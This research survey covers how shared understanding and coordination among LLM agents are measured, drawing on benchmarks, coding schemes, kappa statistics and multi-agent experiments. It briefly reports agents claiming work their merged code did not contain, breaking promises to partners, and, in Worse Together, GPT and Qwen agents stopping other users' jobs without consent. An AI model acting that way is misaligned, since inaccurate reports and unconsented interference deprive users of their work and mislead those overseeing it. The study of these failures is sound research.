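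Even a strong model's score would need careful interpretation. Like the overhearers in the reference games, the model reads about other agents' work, and the question includes a cue that somebody's knowledge matters. The supervisor agent had no such cue when it made its mistake.

### Whether the answers predict what agents do

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' answers with their actions on the same tasks. Small teams of agents did jobs in a simulated house, where each could enter only some rooms, knew some facts the others didn't, and could send only a few messages. The researchers kept a task only if agents could complete it when given all the private facts. A team succeeded if the right objects ended up in the right places. Afterwards, each agent answered questions about what another agent knew, such as what state its partner thought the fridge was in.

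The seven models were Gemini-Pro, Gemini-Flash, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, o3, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2. On the hard tasks, they answered the questions correctly 45.0% of the time on average, but completed the tasks only about 5% of the time. No model completed any task in all three of its attempts, which is a stricter measure than the average. The gap between the averages is wide, although a task takes many correct steps and a question only one. Juneja and colleagues had also generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that current models failed.

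Of 40 failures examined, 37 were attributed to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent opened the fridge as required but never told the teammates who needed to know. Such an agent might still answer correctly if asked what its teammates know, because the question would make it consider something it had ignored while acting.

Teams can also succeed at tasks more often than they answer the questions correctly. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 39.2% of attempts but answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while Gemini-Flash succeeded in 42.5% of attempts and also answered 27.5% correctly. Wrong answers therefore don't prove that a team can't coordinate. The team may have managed without the belief being tested, or the model may use information that it reports badly.

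A single action tests only the beliefs it depends on. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents scattered medical or disaster-response information, some of it false. They scored each group's answer to the current question separately from the set of facts it had ended up with. Across seven GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, groups answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but scored only 43.1% for the facts. On medical questions that the agents could answer from the information they all had at the start, GPT-5 scored 86.2% for answers and 33.2% for facts. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because groups could guess on the multiple-choice questions. However, when the researchers asked for broader treatment plans based on facts that still contained errors, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with plans based on the correct record.

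A check against behaviour therefore needs a later action that depends on the belief. In the spring list example, the researcher could question copies of both agents and let the originals continue. If the second agent's copy names the customer list and the original then archives that list, the answer probably reflects what guided the action. If the original stops to ask which list its partner meant, it was less certain than the copy's answer suggested. The test works only because there are two lists, since with one the agent would archive it whatever it thought its partner meant.

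Changing the belief is a stronger test. The researcher could add a message to the second agent's context saying that its partner means the suppliers, then question a copy of the agent and watch what the original does. If the copy's answer changes but the original still archives the customer list, the agent has read the message without acting on it. Beliefs about what a partner knows can also affect behavior. If the first agent learns that its partner can't see the supplier list, it should stop writing "the spring list" and give the full file name. Comparing runs with and without questions would show whether the questions had changed the outcome, which matters most when the agents can remember them.

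### Measures that ask no questions

Information theory offers a way to study a group from its behaviour alone. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that two agents carry about some outcome into four parts:

total information = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

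Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a card marked 0 or 1, dealt at random. If the outcome is whether the cards match, one card alone doesn't help predict it, but both together determine it, so the information is synergistic. If instead both hold copies of the same card and the outcome is its number, the information is redundant, because either agent could supply it.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent named a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to behave differently from one another. One of Riedl's tests compares the group with its members:

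score = information in the group's current error about its next error − the sum of the information in each agent's current guess about that error

A positive score means that the group's course is more predictable than its members' separate guesses can explain. After a correction for bias, scores were typically positive under all three of Riedl's prompts. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence comes from pooling many groups. Groups coordinated more closely when the prompt gave agents personalities and told them to think about what the others might do, but their success rate did not rise significantly. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results, but the small Llama-3.1-8B mostly failed to coordinate.

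Synergy is a poor measure of shared understanding. These agents exchanged no messages, so they couldn't build shared understanding through conversation. And if two agents understood "the spring list" in the same way, their information about which file to archive would be redundant. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can only be redundant. A researcher looking for shared understanding would therefore expect redundancy and have to rule out shared training as its source. Synergy is closer to what the divided mazes required, because the route depended on both halves of the map.

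The same mathematics can describe the inside of a model. Riedl and Rosas report work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues on attention heads, the components that carry information between words, in models including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Synergy was strongest in the middle layers, and disabling the most synergistic heads hurt performance disproportionately on complex tasks. These results suggest where a model combines information, but not which file it takes a name to mean. To learn that, a researcher would need to find internal activity that differs between the two readings of "the spring list", alter it, and see whether the agent archives the other file. If it did, that would be evidence of a belief that wasn't prompted by a question.

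Other researchers have tried to track common ground automatically during a conversation. In *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*, Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on recordings of people doing a task together in one room. It used their speech, tone of voice, gestures and actions to identify which statements everyone accepted as true and which questions remained open. A 2025 system called *TRACE* does this in real time. A similar tracker could flag when two agents appear to have agreed on something, so that a researcher knows when to question them. It would probably record "Will do" as acceptance of the plan to archive the spring list. To catch the misunderstanding, it would also need to record separately what each agent took the name to mean, as in the MapTask annotation.

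## Coding transcripts for grounding and its failures

Researchers can question a copy of an agent only if they control the run. Often they have only a log of finished conversations, sometimes thousands of them. They analyze the log by coding it, which means defining a set of labels, applying them to the messages and counting the results.

### From messages to counts

A coding scheme for the spring list exchange might have labels for acknowledgements, clarification questions and repairs. The definitions have to make clear which label applies in ambiguous cases. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) separates clarification questions, which check what somebody meant, from follow-up questions, which ask for more about something already understood. It mentions Benotti and Blackburn's test of putting "O.K." in front of the question. "O.K. Do you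 mean the supplier list?" sounds odd, so the question is probably a clarification, while "O.K. Who else uses the list?" sounds fine and is probably a follow-up.

At least two people label the same sample of messages separately, to check that different readers apply the definitions the same way. The percentage of matching labels can mislead if a label is rare. For example, if two annotators each mark 10 of 100 messages as repairs but have only 5 of those messages in common, their labels match on 90% of the messages, even though they agree on only half of the repairs each of them marked.

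| | B marks a repair | B marks no repair |
|---|---|---|
| A marks a repair | 5 | 5 |
| A marks no repair | 5 | 85 |

The annotators agree on 90 messages out of 100, which sounds excellent. But if each had picked 10 messages at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

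Two annotators who each pick 10% of the messages would be expected to agree on 82% of all messages by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If they picked no messages in common, they would still agree on 80%, but kappa would be −0.11.

In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, a model judge looked for failures on the user's side of 100 conversations. A person had found no such failures in 90 of them. The judge agreed with the person 77% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14. Marking every conversation "pass" would have produced 90% agreement and a kappa of zero.

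Once human coders agree well enough, a model judge applies the scheme to the whole log. Its accuracy depends heavily on how its instructions are worded. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues scored GPT-4 as a judge on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and wrong labels. On clarification questions, it scored 0.40 when the prompt contained only definitions and 0.85 when it also included examples.

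A judge may do as well as a person and still not do very well. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled the errors in agents' attempts at reasoning problems and agreed with a kappa of 0.47. A GPT-5.6 judge averaged a kappa of 0.54 with them. It matched one of them on 84.5% of decisions and the other on 91.5%, so its apparent accuracy depended on whose labels counted as correct. Using the majority label from several people helps because it evens out their individual habits. This is probably why, in Sun and colleagues' four-stage coding of failed puzzles, the judge agreed better with the experts' majority label on invented facts than the experts did with one another.

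### Grounding acts between people and models

Most of this work began with studies of people talking to chatbots. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues took conversations from emotional support, English lessons and charity fundraising, cut them off at various points, and had GPT-3.5 write the supporter's, teacher's or fundraiser's next message. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than the real ones to contain a clarification, a follow-up question or a plain acknowledgement.

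They also used kappa to measure whether the model asked questions at the same points as people did. In the emotional support conversations, prompting GPT-3.5 to ask more raised its follow-up questions from 11% of messages to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. Its kappa with people on when to ask rose only from 0.12 to 0.26, compared with 0.36 between two people. The prompt mostly made the model ask more often, and a count of grounding acts would not show that many of its questions came where a human supporter would not have asked.

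Training may explain part of the original shortage. In a dataset developers use to teach models which of two answers is better, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. As Mistral 7B was trained on this data, it agreed less with people about when to use each act. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are now very old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

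*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studies real conversation logs. WildChat and Bing Chat contain conversations between people and OpenAI models, while in MultiWOZ a person plays the assistant. Three of the researchers labelled a sample, discussed their disagreements and labelled it again, reaching an agreement (kappa) of 0.71. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the rest, with an average score of 0.75 on the same scale from 0 to 1.

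Their best-known finding is that language models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification. The people in this comparison were the models' own users, who clarified in 6% of turns, while the models clarified in 2%. Human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of turns. Assistants may have less to clarify than users, or these tasks may have been clear enough, so the finding is poor evidence that models clarify less than a person would in the same role.

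The other differences are harder to explain by role. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. They also produced more acknowledgements than people did, which Shaikh and colleagues say gives a false sense of understanding. Trouble tended to continue. In WildChat, 12% of opening messages showed that something had gone wrong, for example by rewording a request from an earlier session, and after such a message the next one had a 30% chance of showing more trouble.

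The researchers used these logs to build RIFTS, a set of 1,740 opening requests that tests whether a model asks a question when it should. The models tested included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They correctly asked nothing in 96% of the cases that needed no question, but responded as the test required in only 2% of the others. The answer key, which comes from a model trained to predict how users would continue the conversation, is debatable. For example, it requires a clarifying question in reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", although many people would be happy with a list of causes.

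### When fewer repairs mean less understanding

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) combines message labels with a task that has a right answer. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 on puzzles. A helper who could see a target pattern told a worker which four of 24 pieces to place and where. People and GPT-4.1 played both roles, and half of the helpers could also see the worker's progress. GPT-5.2 labelled each message as a presentation, a clarification, a repair or an acceptance.

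In earlier research on a similar puzzle, human pairs without a shared view compensated by asking and confirming more, but the pairs with GPT-4.1 didn't. Without the shared view, they completed fewer patterns correctly, yet GPT-4.1 workers gave fewer clarifications, human helpers made fewer repairs, and acceptances such as "ok done" dominated. The total number of words was about the same.

The patterns show that pairs without a shared view made fewer repairs because they were missing their mistakes. In one exchange, a human worker asked "is that right?" and GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the board, then went on to the next piece. Judged by the labels alone, these pairs would seem to understand each other better, so a low rate of repair is ambiguous unless researchers also know how the task went.

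Repairs can also fail to last. One helper told GPT-4.1 to rotate a striped piece by 90 degrees, and had to repeat the instruction when the piece came up in the next puzzle. A coder who labels single messages would count two repairs. *Communicating about Space* (2026) studies pairs of agents that see a scene from different positions, and its judge instead scores the whole conversation. The judge gives credit only if the agents recover from a wrong line of reasoning before they answer.

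The labels transfer easily to conversations between agents, since a clarification question looks similar whoever writes it, but the rates from the chat logs may not transfer. People did most of the asking and correcting in those logs. A pair of agents has no person to do this, so a misunderstanding could last longer. The agents also have no user to satisfy with a quick answer, and they may be prompted to confirm everything, as in the basket game with GPT-5.2. Researchers need new baselines for agents, preferably from human pairs doing the same task by text.

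### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Other schemes label what went wrong. The best known for teams of agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Its 1,642 records come from seven software frameworks for running agents together, and Ishfaq and Melo drew their belief questions from them. Human experts identified 14 types of failure in a sample of the records, and a model judge labeled the rest. The agents ran on models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, all several generations old, so how often each failure occurs may be quite different today.

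MAST's experts reached a kappa of 0.88 while refining the definitions together over several rounds. Annotators usually agree less on their first attempt. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators worked independently, and their agreement on a measure similar to kappa was 0.72 for which agent had caused a failure and 0.64 for which step. After discussion, they agreed on every case. MAST's kappa shows that people can learn to apply its definitions consistently, but a newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse.

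In the latest version of MAST, 32.3% of failures fall under misalignment between agents. Ishfaq and Melo interpret this category as agents failing to track one another's roles, knowledge or intentions, but its six types cover a wider range of failures.

| Type of misalignment | Share of all failures | Could missing common ground explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Yes, if the agent went ahead on its own reading of an unclear message |
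| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Perhaps, but the agent may have understood the input and rejected it |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | Probably a fault in the software |
| Drifting off the task, withholding information, or acting against one's own reasoning | 21.4% together | Sometimes; a transcript rarely settles it |

The two failure types most likely to reflect misunderstanding between agents, failing to ask and ignoring input, account for 8.7% of failures. Withholding information could also count if the agent didn't realise that its partner lacked the information. The category's 32.3% is therefore closer to an upper limit on how often agents misunderstand each other than to an estimate of it.

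Design faults can also look like lost understanding. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST comes from systems whose agents share a workspace and a central controller. It argues that restarted conversations, repeated steps and lost conversation history require such a shared process and do not arise when each agent has its own context. This seems too strong for lost history, since software can also truncate a single agent's context. Such a loss would remove common ground, but fixing it would require storing the history better rather than improving communication between the agents.

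*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to agents diagnosing faults. Its overall shares are identical to MAST's, so they are not a replication. But it also compares failed and successful runs of three newer models. Agents wrongly approved a faulty result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. This error is clearly associated with failure, but it is also common in successful runs, so counting it only in failures would exaggerate its importance.

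### PARLEY's six types

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) built a coding scheme from the transcripts themselves. They ran 400 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o, 100 for each of four puzzles. GPT-4o was already old when the study appeared in November 2026, so the study's value is as a demonstration of the method.

| Puzzle | What the pair must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Tangrams | One agent describes four figures that the other must put in order | 34% |
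| Map | One agent sees the map and directs the other, who can move | 55% |
| Grid | Both see the target pattern, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% |
| Scenes | Find what is missing from two versions of a picture | 80% |

The pairs succeeded in 60.5% of conversations overall. GPT-4o then read every transcript, including the successful ones, and listed all the errors it could find, 1,621 in total. For each error, it also wrote a general description that left out the details of the puzzle, such as "The agents repeated a failed approach without variation." Software converted the descriptions into lists of numbers, grouped similar ones into three clusters, and split each cluster in two. GPT-4o proposed names for the clusters, which the researchers refined.

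| Type of error | Share of the 1,621 errors |
|---|---|
| Verification: wrong beliefs about progress, or declaring success too soon | 34.7% |
| Feedback integration: not acting on an error message or a partner's correction | 21.2% |
| Grounding: vague, wordy or repetitive messages | 17.4% |
| Progress tracking: losing track of what the pair has tried | 15.1% |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% |
| Visual interpretation | 5.6% |

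Grounding errors made up 17.4% of the errors GPT-4o listed, which doesn't mean they caused 17.4% of the failed conversations. At least one grounding error appeared in 62.7% of failed conversations, but also in 42.1% of successful ones. The definition also concerns how messages read, so a short, clear message that the partner misunderstood might not count as an error, while a wordy one that the partner understood might.

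The number of types depended on where the researchers chose to stop dividing the clusters. The types also partly reflect the puzzles, even though the descriptions left out the puzzles' details. The grid produced 96.7% of the visual errors, and the map produced 81.6% of the spatial errors.

Feedback errors best distinguished failures from successes, appearing in 78.5% of failures and 21.5% of successes. Some of this difference comes from the way the puzzles work, because a pair that solves the puzzle on its first attempt never gets an error message to ignore. Failed pairs also tended to talk for longer (every conversation that ended within six turns was a success), which gave them more chances to make any kind of error.

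Verification errors were more common in successes (89.3%) than in failures (70.3%). This difference partly reflects which puzzle a pair had, because most verification errors came from the two easiest puzzles, the grid and the scenes. When Hernandez and Wilson adjusted for the puzzle and for the other errors, verification errors were associated with failure. Neither comparison shows what would have happened if the pairs had checked their work properly.

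Hernandez and Wilson then added six instructions to the prompts and ran 200 more conversations. Success rose to 70.5%. The overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), but the gains on individual puzzles were too small to be reliable. They see this as support for the six types, but the instructions don't correspond closely to them. None mentions images or spatial layout, and some would suit almost any puzzle, such as changing one thing at a time and never resubmitting a failed answer. The study didn't compare the instructions with an equally long set of general tips, so it shows that instructions can help GPT-4o pairs, but better grounding may have had little to do with the improvement.

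### Asking for errors

In PARLEY, the same model played the puzzles, judged the transcripts and first named the types. A judge may miss mistakes that it would make itself. If GPT-4o tends to misread a grid when playing, it may also accept that misreading in a transcript. A judge from a different company would help, as would a person labelling a sample. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports agreement between a person and a model separately from agreement between two people.

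The wording of the prompt can also affect which errors a model reports. PARLEY's prompt asked for "ALL distinct cognitive errors" and warned that successful conversations might contain some. GPT-4o found about four per conversation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how prompt wording affected a judge of step-by-step reasoning. With a prompt focused on missing steps, the judge found 11 percentage points more of them than with a prompt listing several kinds of error, but the share of faultless examples it marked as faulty rose from 20% to 50%.

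Stronger models do not necessarily avoid the problem. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave judges the records of a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B and asked for the first mistake, if there was one. Ten of the runs had succeeded. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of these ten, GPT-5.5 in four, and o3 in three. A human annotator reported a mistake in one, and Claude Opus 5.5, which read the runs from the same pages as the human, reported none.

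A mistake in a successful run can be real. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether judges could spot a false statement that the researchers had planted in source documents. People reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had raised an alarm although the answer did not contain the planted statement. In 22 of them the judge had found a different, genuine error, and none was clearly a false alarm. A high count of errors in successful conversations may therefore mean that the judge reports too many errors or that the agents recover well. To tell which, people would need to check a sample of the labels without knowing how the conversations ended. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* has annotators decide first whether there was a failure, and its test includes steps with no failure.

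Judges can also overestimate understanding by treating visible signs of cooperation as evidence of it. In Yao and colleagues' bargaining game, the judge tagged rounds in which an agent openly shared project details, because such sharing can support grounding. In one tagged round, an agent listed what its three projects needed, and its partner, misled by the projects' identical names, objected that the list did not match its own rule sheet. The tag correctly records what the first agent did, but a researcher who added up such tags to measure shared understanding would count this misunderstanding as a success.

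### From a label to a cause

Even a correct label may mark something that made no difference. Shen and colleagues tested this by restarting the coding agent many times from different points in a failed run. The share of restarts that succeed gives the chance of success at each point, and the loss at a step is a simple subtraction:

drop at a step = chance of success just before the step − chance of success just after it

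If an agent would succeed in 60% of restarts from before it adopts a theory about a bug, but only 10% from afterwards, then adopting the theory lowered its chance of success by 50 percentage points, and any later error messages are symptoms of that step. The four OpenAI judges were given 47 failed runs and labelled the step in each where they thought the first mistake occurred. At 66% of the steps they labelled, the chance of success did not drop. Only seven of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop.

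The human annotator was not clearly better, since the chance of success did not drop at five of the ten steps tested from the annotator's labels. Restarting the agent at the point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting where a judge had placed the mistake slightly lowered it.

These were single agents repairing software, so the percentages may not apply to conversations. Sixteen restarts on each side of a labelled step can also miss a small drop. A mistake the agent usually recovers from is still a mistake, even if it isn't why the run failed. But the results give reason not to assume that the most common label in a set of failures is their main cause.

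*DoVer* (2025) treats each label as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the run. *EDGE* (2026) similarly uses MAST's records, removing a labelled error and checking whether the later errors still occur. However, one model judge decides whether the error is gone and another assesses the effect, so mistakes in judging could affect both steps.

A researcher could save both agents' context windows just before a labelled misunderstanding and continue from there many times. In some runs, the speaker would send a clearer message, such as "the list of suppliers, not customers". In others, it would send an equally long but irrelevant reminder, to control for the effect of any interruption. If the pair succeeded more often only with the clearer message, the misunderstanding had contributed to the failures. If both sets of runs failed equally often, the label might still be accurate, but something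 else would have caused the failures.

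## Agents working together on code and shared resources

In software projects, researchers can check coordination by running tests instead of relying on a judge's reading of a transcript. If two agents have different ideas about a function they are both changing, the combined program may well fail its tests. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and each adds one feature. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. The researchers had confirmed that the features were compatible by writing a joint solution themselves.

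For comparison, a single agent implemented both features. These are the success rates, worked out from the published counts.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% |

Khatua and colleagues describe the loss for the leading models as about half. Calculated from the counts, it is 42% for GPT-5, 45% for Sonnet 4.5 and 61% for MiniMax-M2. All five models are now well behind the best models.

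This is a collaboration gap like the one in the divided mazes, but poor tools probably account for part of it. A single agent can run both features together before it finishes, while a paired agent can't see or run its partner's code and has to rely on the partner's messages. Human programmers would normally fetch each other's changes and test them. CooperBench allows only messages, so its scores don't measure how much of the gap would disappear if the agents could inspect each other's work.

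### What the messages achieved

Letting agents message each other made almost no difference to how often they succeeded, though they spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 27.9% of tasks with or without messages, and Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeeded in 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without.

Messages helped the agents succeed more often, but the merging software masked the effect. The software first tries an ordinary merge, which fails if both agents have changed the same block of lines. If that doesn't produce a working program, it tries keeping both versions of the clashing lines, and then uses a small language model to tidy up the code. When only ordinary merges are counted, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4% and Sonnet 4.5's from 12.3% to 16.7%. The later steps rescued more of the pairs that worked without messages, which eliminated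 the advantage. The agents had mostly used messages to avoid clashing edits, and the software could resolve many of those clashes itself.

Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents manage spatial coordination (agreeing who edits which lines) but neglect semantic coordination (agreeing what the code should do). This neglect may partly reflect the prompt, which instructed agents to prevent merge conflicts, give exact file paths and line numbers, and divide files into separate ranges, but not to compare assumptions about how the features should behave. The researchers say that improving the prompt helped only marginally, but the improvements they describe also dealt mostly with conflicts and line ranges.

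Pairs of agents that opened with a plan had merge conflicts in 29.4% of tasks, compared with 51.5% for pairs that didn't. Pairs that avoided conflicts sent about two plans for every question, while pairs with conflicts sent 1.3. Khatua and colleagues interpret the questions as a symptom of trouble. If they are right, counting clarification questions as signs of grounding would give the struggling pairs a better score.

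### A default value that nobody corrected

One failed task comes from Jinja, a library for filling in templates such as web pages. Its groupby function sorts items into groups, for example users by city. The first agent had to add an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities, off by default to match how the library already sorts. The second agent had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines at the top of the function, so the agents had to coordinate.

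The two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about where to edit. The first agent announced that it would change lines 1161 to 1230 and told its partner where to insert the other option. The second said it would wait. The first agent also wrote that its own option should be off by default, but the second never confirmed this. The second agent then added both options to its own copy to avoid a conflict, and reported a function in which the first agent's option was on by default. The first agent did not object, and the pair failed the task.

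Both values appeared in the agents' messages, although Khatua and colleagues say that the agents never discussed them. The first agent had stated the right value, and the second agent's report showed that it had a different one in mind. The first agent only needed to compare the report with its own instructions to repair the misunderstanding.

### Expectation, commitment and communication

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and gave each one main cause:

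- Expectation (42%): one agent says clearly what it is doing, and its partner carries on as if it were not.
- Commitment (32%): an agent doesn't do what it promised.
- Communication (26%): agents leave questions unanswered or don't pass on what the other needs.

In one expectation failure, an agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where the function would go. The first agent then wrote its code as though the function would not exist. It had the right information in its context window but did not act on it, so repeating the message might not have helped.

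The commitment failures resemble the abandoned agreements in the bargaining game, but self-interest is a much weaker explanation here. A broken merge fails both features, so an agent gains nothing by breaking its word. In one run, an agent promised to add two settings and later reported that it had added both, but the merged program contained only one. Such a report may be false from the start, or it may be true of the agent's own copy and become false in the merge. In another run, one agent rewrote a whole section of code and wiped out its partner's additions, although the merge reported no conflict. Evaluators need to check each agent's own copy as well as the merged program to tell a false report from work lost in the merge.

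The percentages are rough because they come from 50 runs, so 42% is 21 cases. Khatua and colleagues also had GPT-5 label the visible symptoms of failure, such as duplicated work, and people agreed with its labels in 48 of 50 cases. They report no similar check for the causes of failure, which take more interpretation to identify.

### Large groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which every agent in a group was a copy of the same Claude model. One task was to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Forty-five agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside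 the code assigned to the independent agents. Within that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary, but the group found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, along with 254 others. It is hard to tell how much of this came from coordination, because the group was also free to search anywhere. A fairer comparison would give independent agents the same freedom but no forum. The task also needs little shared understanding, since an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work.

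Agents depend on each other much more when they build one program. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a fantasy game in a shared code repository. It measured the share of proposed changes that the agents merged, and how much of the code in a typical agent's files came from other agents. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked in the same files but merged few of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while working on shared code.

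Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 would have looked similar on merge rate alone, although the first two had mostly avoided the problem. Sonnet 5's result is better evidence of coordination, but it is still limited because changes that merge cleanly can still contain incompatible assumptions, as in CooperBench. All the models made bad games.

The agents were copies of one model, and their similar habits sometimes made coordination harder. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment each created a branch (a separate line of work) called "mvp-game-loop". Choosing the same name without discussion would count as success in a reference game, but these agents needed different names and different jobs.

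Anthropic also tested whether groups could pool scattered facts, using hidden-profile tasks with two options. Groups of four Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups of other Claude models did so in 17% to 36% of runs, below the 50% expected by chance, while single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. Stronger models had not been reliably better on HiddenBench, but Mythos 5's lead suggests that this weakness can be greatly reduced. It is unclear from the votes alone whether the weaker groups failed to share the decisive facts or failed to use them.

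### When every user has an agent

The agents in these groups worked for the same person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but drew on one shared resource. It compared teams of separate agents that could message each other with a single agent that served every user. The models were Qwen3.8-max, GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, though not every model took part in every environment. The table gives the Claude results for three of the four environments. The first two rows are percentages of the best possible value, and the third is a success rate.

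| Shared resource | What counts | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a release | Value of merged changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

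In the fourth environment, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. All the environments except the merge queue make up MAMUBench, a public benchmark with 74 scenarios.

The same loss had different causes in different environments. In the group orders, many agents hadn't read their messages. In 94% to 99% of runs, the user's request went to the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's context window at the time of ordering in only 47% to 67%. The software held new messages until the agent's next turn, so an agent could check out while a message was waiting. When the request was in the context window, agents honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it was not.

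Paliskara and colleagues took failed runs by the Claude teams and ran them again with different fixes.

| Change to the failed runs | Opus 5, request honoured | Sonnet 5, request honoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on items and users' agents confirming them | 78.9% | 72.0% |

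The first row is needed because outcomes vary so much by chance. Without it, the leader would seem to have fixed nearly half of Opus 5's failures, but a plain rerun does equally well. Making agents read their messages first clearly helped. The confirmations in the last row resemble Clark and Schaefer's acceptance phase, but the extra improvement is too uncertain to show that they helped.

Most of what this fix repaired was a delivery problem, since an agent can't misunderstand a message it hasn't seen. But about a third of the time or more, an agent had the request in view and still didn't honour it. It may have misread the request, lost track of it, or put its own user first.

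### Missing priorities, unused facts and opposed goals

Agents that shared a computing budget mainly lacked a decision about whose jobs came first. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents did something during the run, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader that had no jobs of its own and told it to get the most value out of the budget. With four or eight users, the Claude teams with such a leader did better than even the single agent. The teams seem to have needed a shared ranking more than a leader. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader if every agent received the release manager's order of priority. Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the last item.

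Agents sometimes got good results without having agreed on anything. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

The clinic is the best test of whether agents combined what they knew, because the researchers varied how the facts arrived. The facts that made a patient's case urgent either all came in one call or were spread over two to five calls, which could reach different agents. The table shows how many percentage points the team was behind the single agent.

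| Model | Gap, all facts in one call | Gap, facts spread over several calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.3 | 25.3 |
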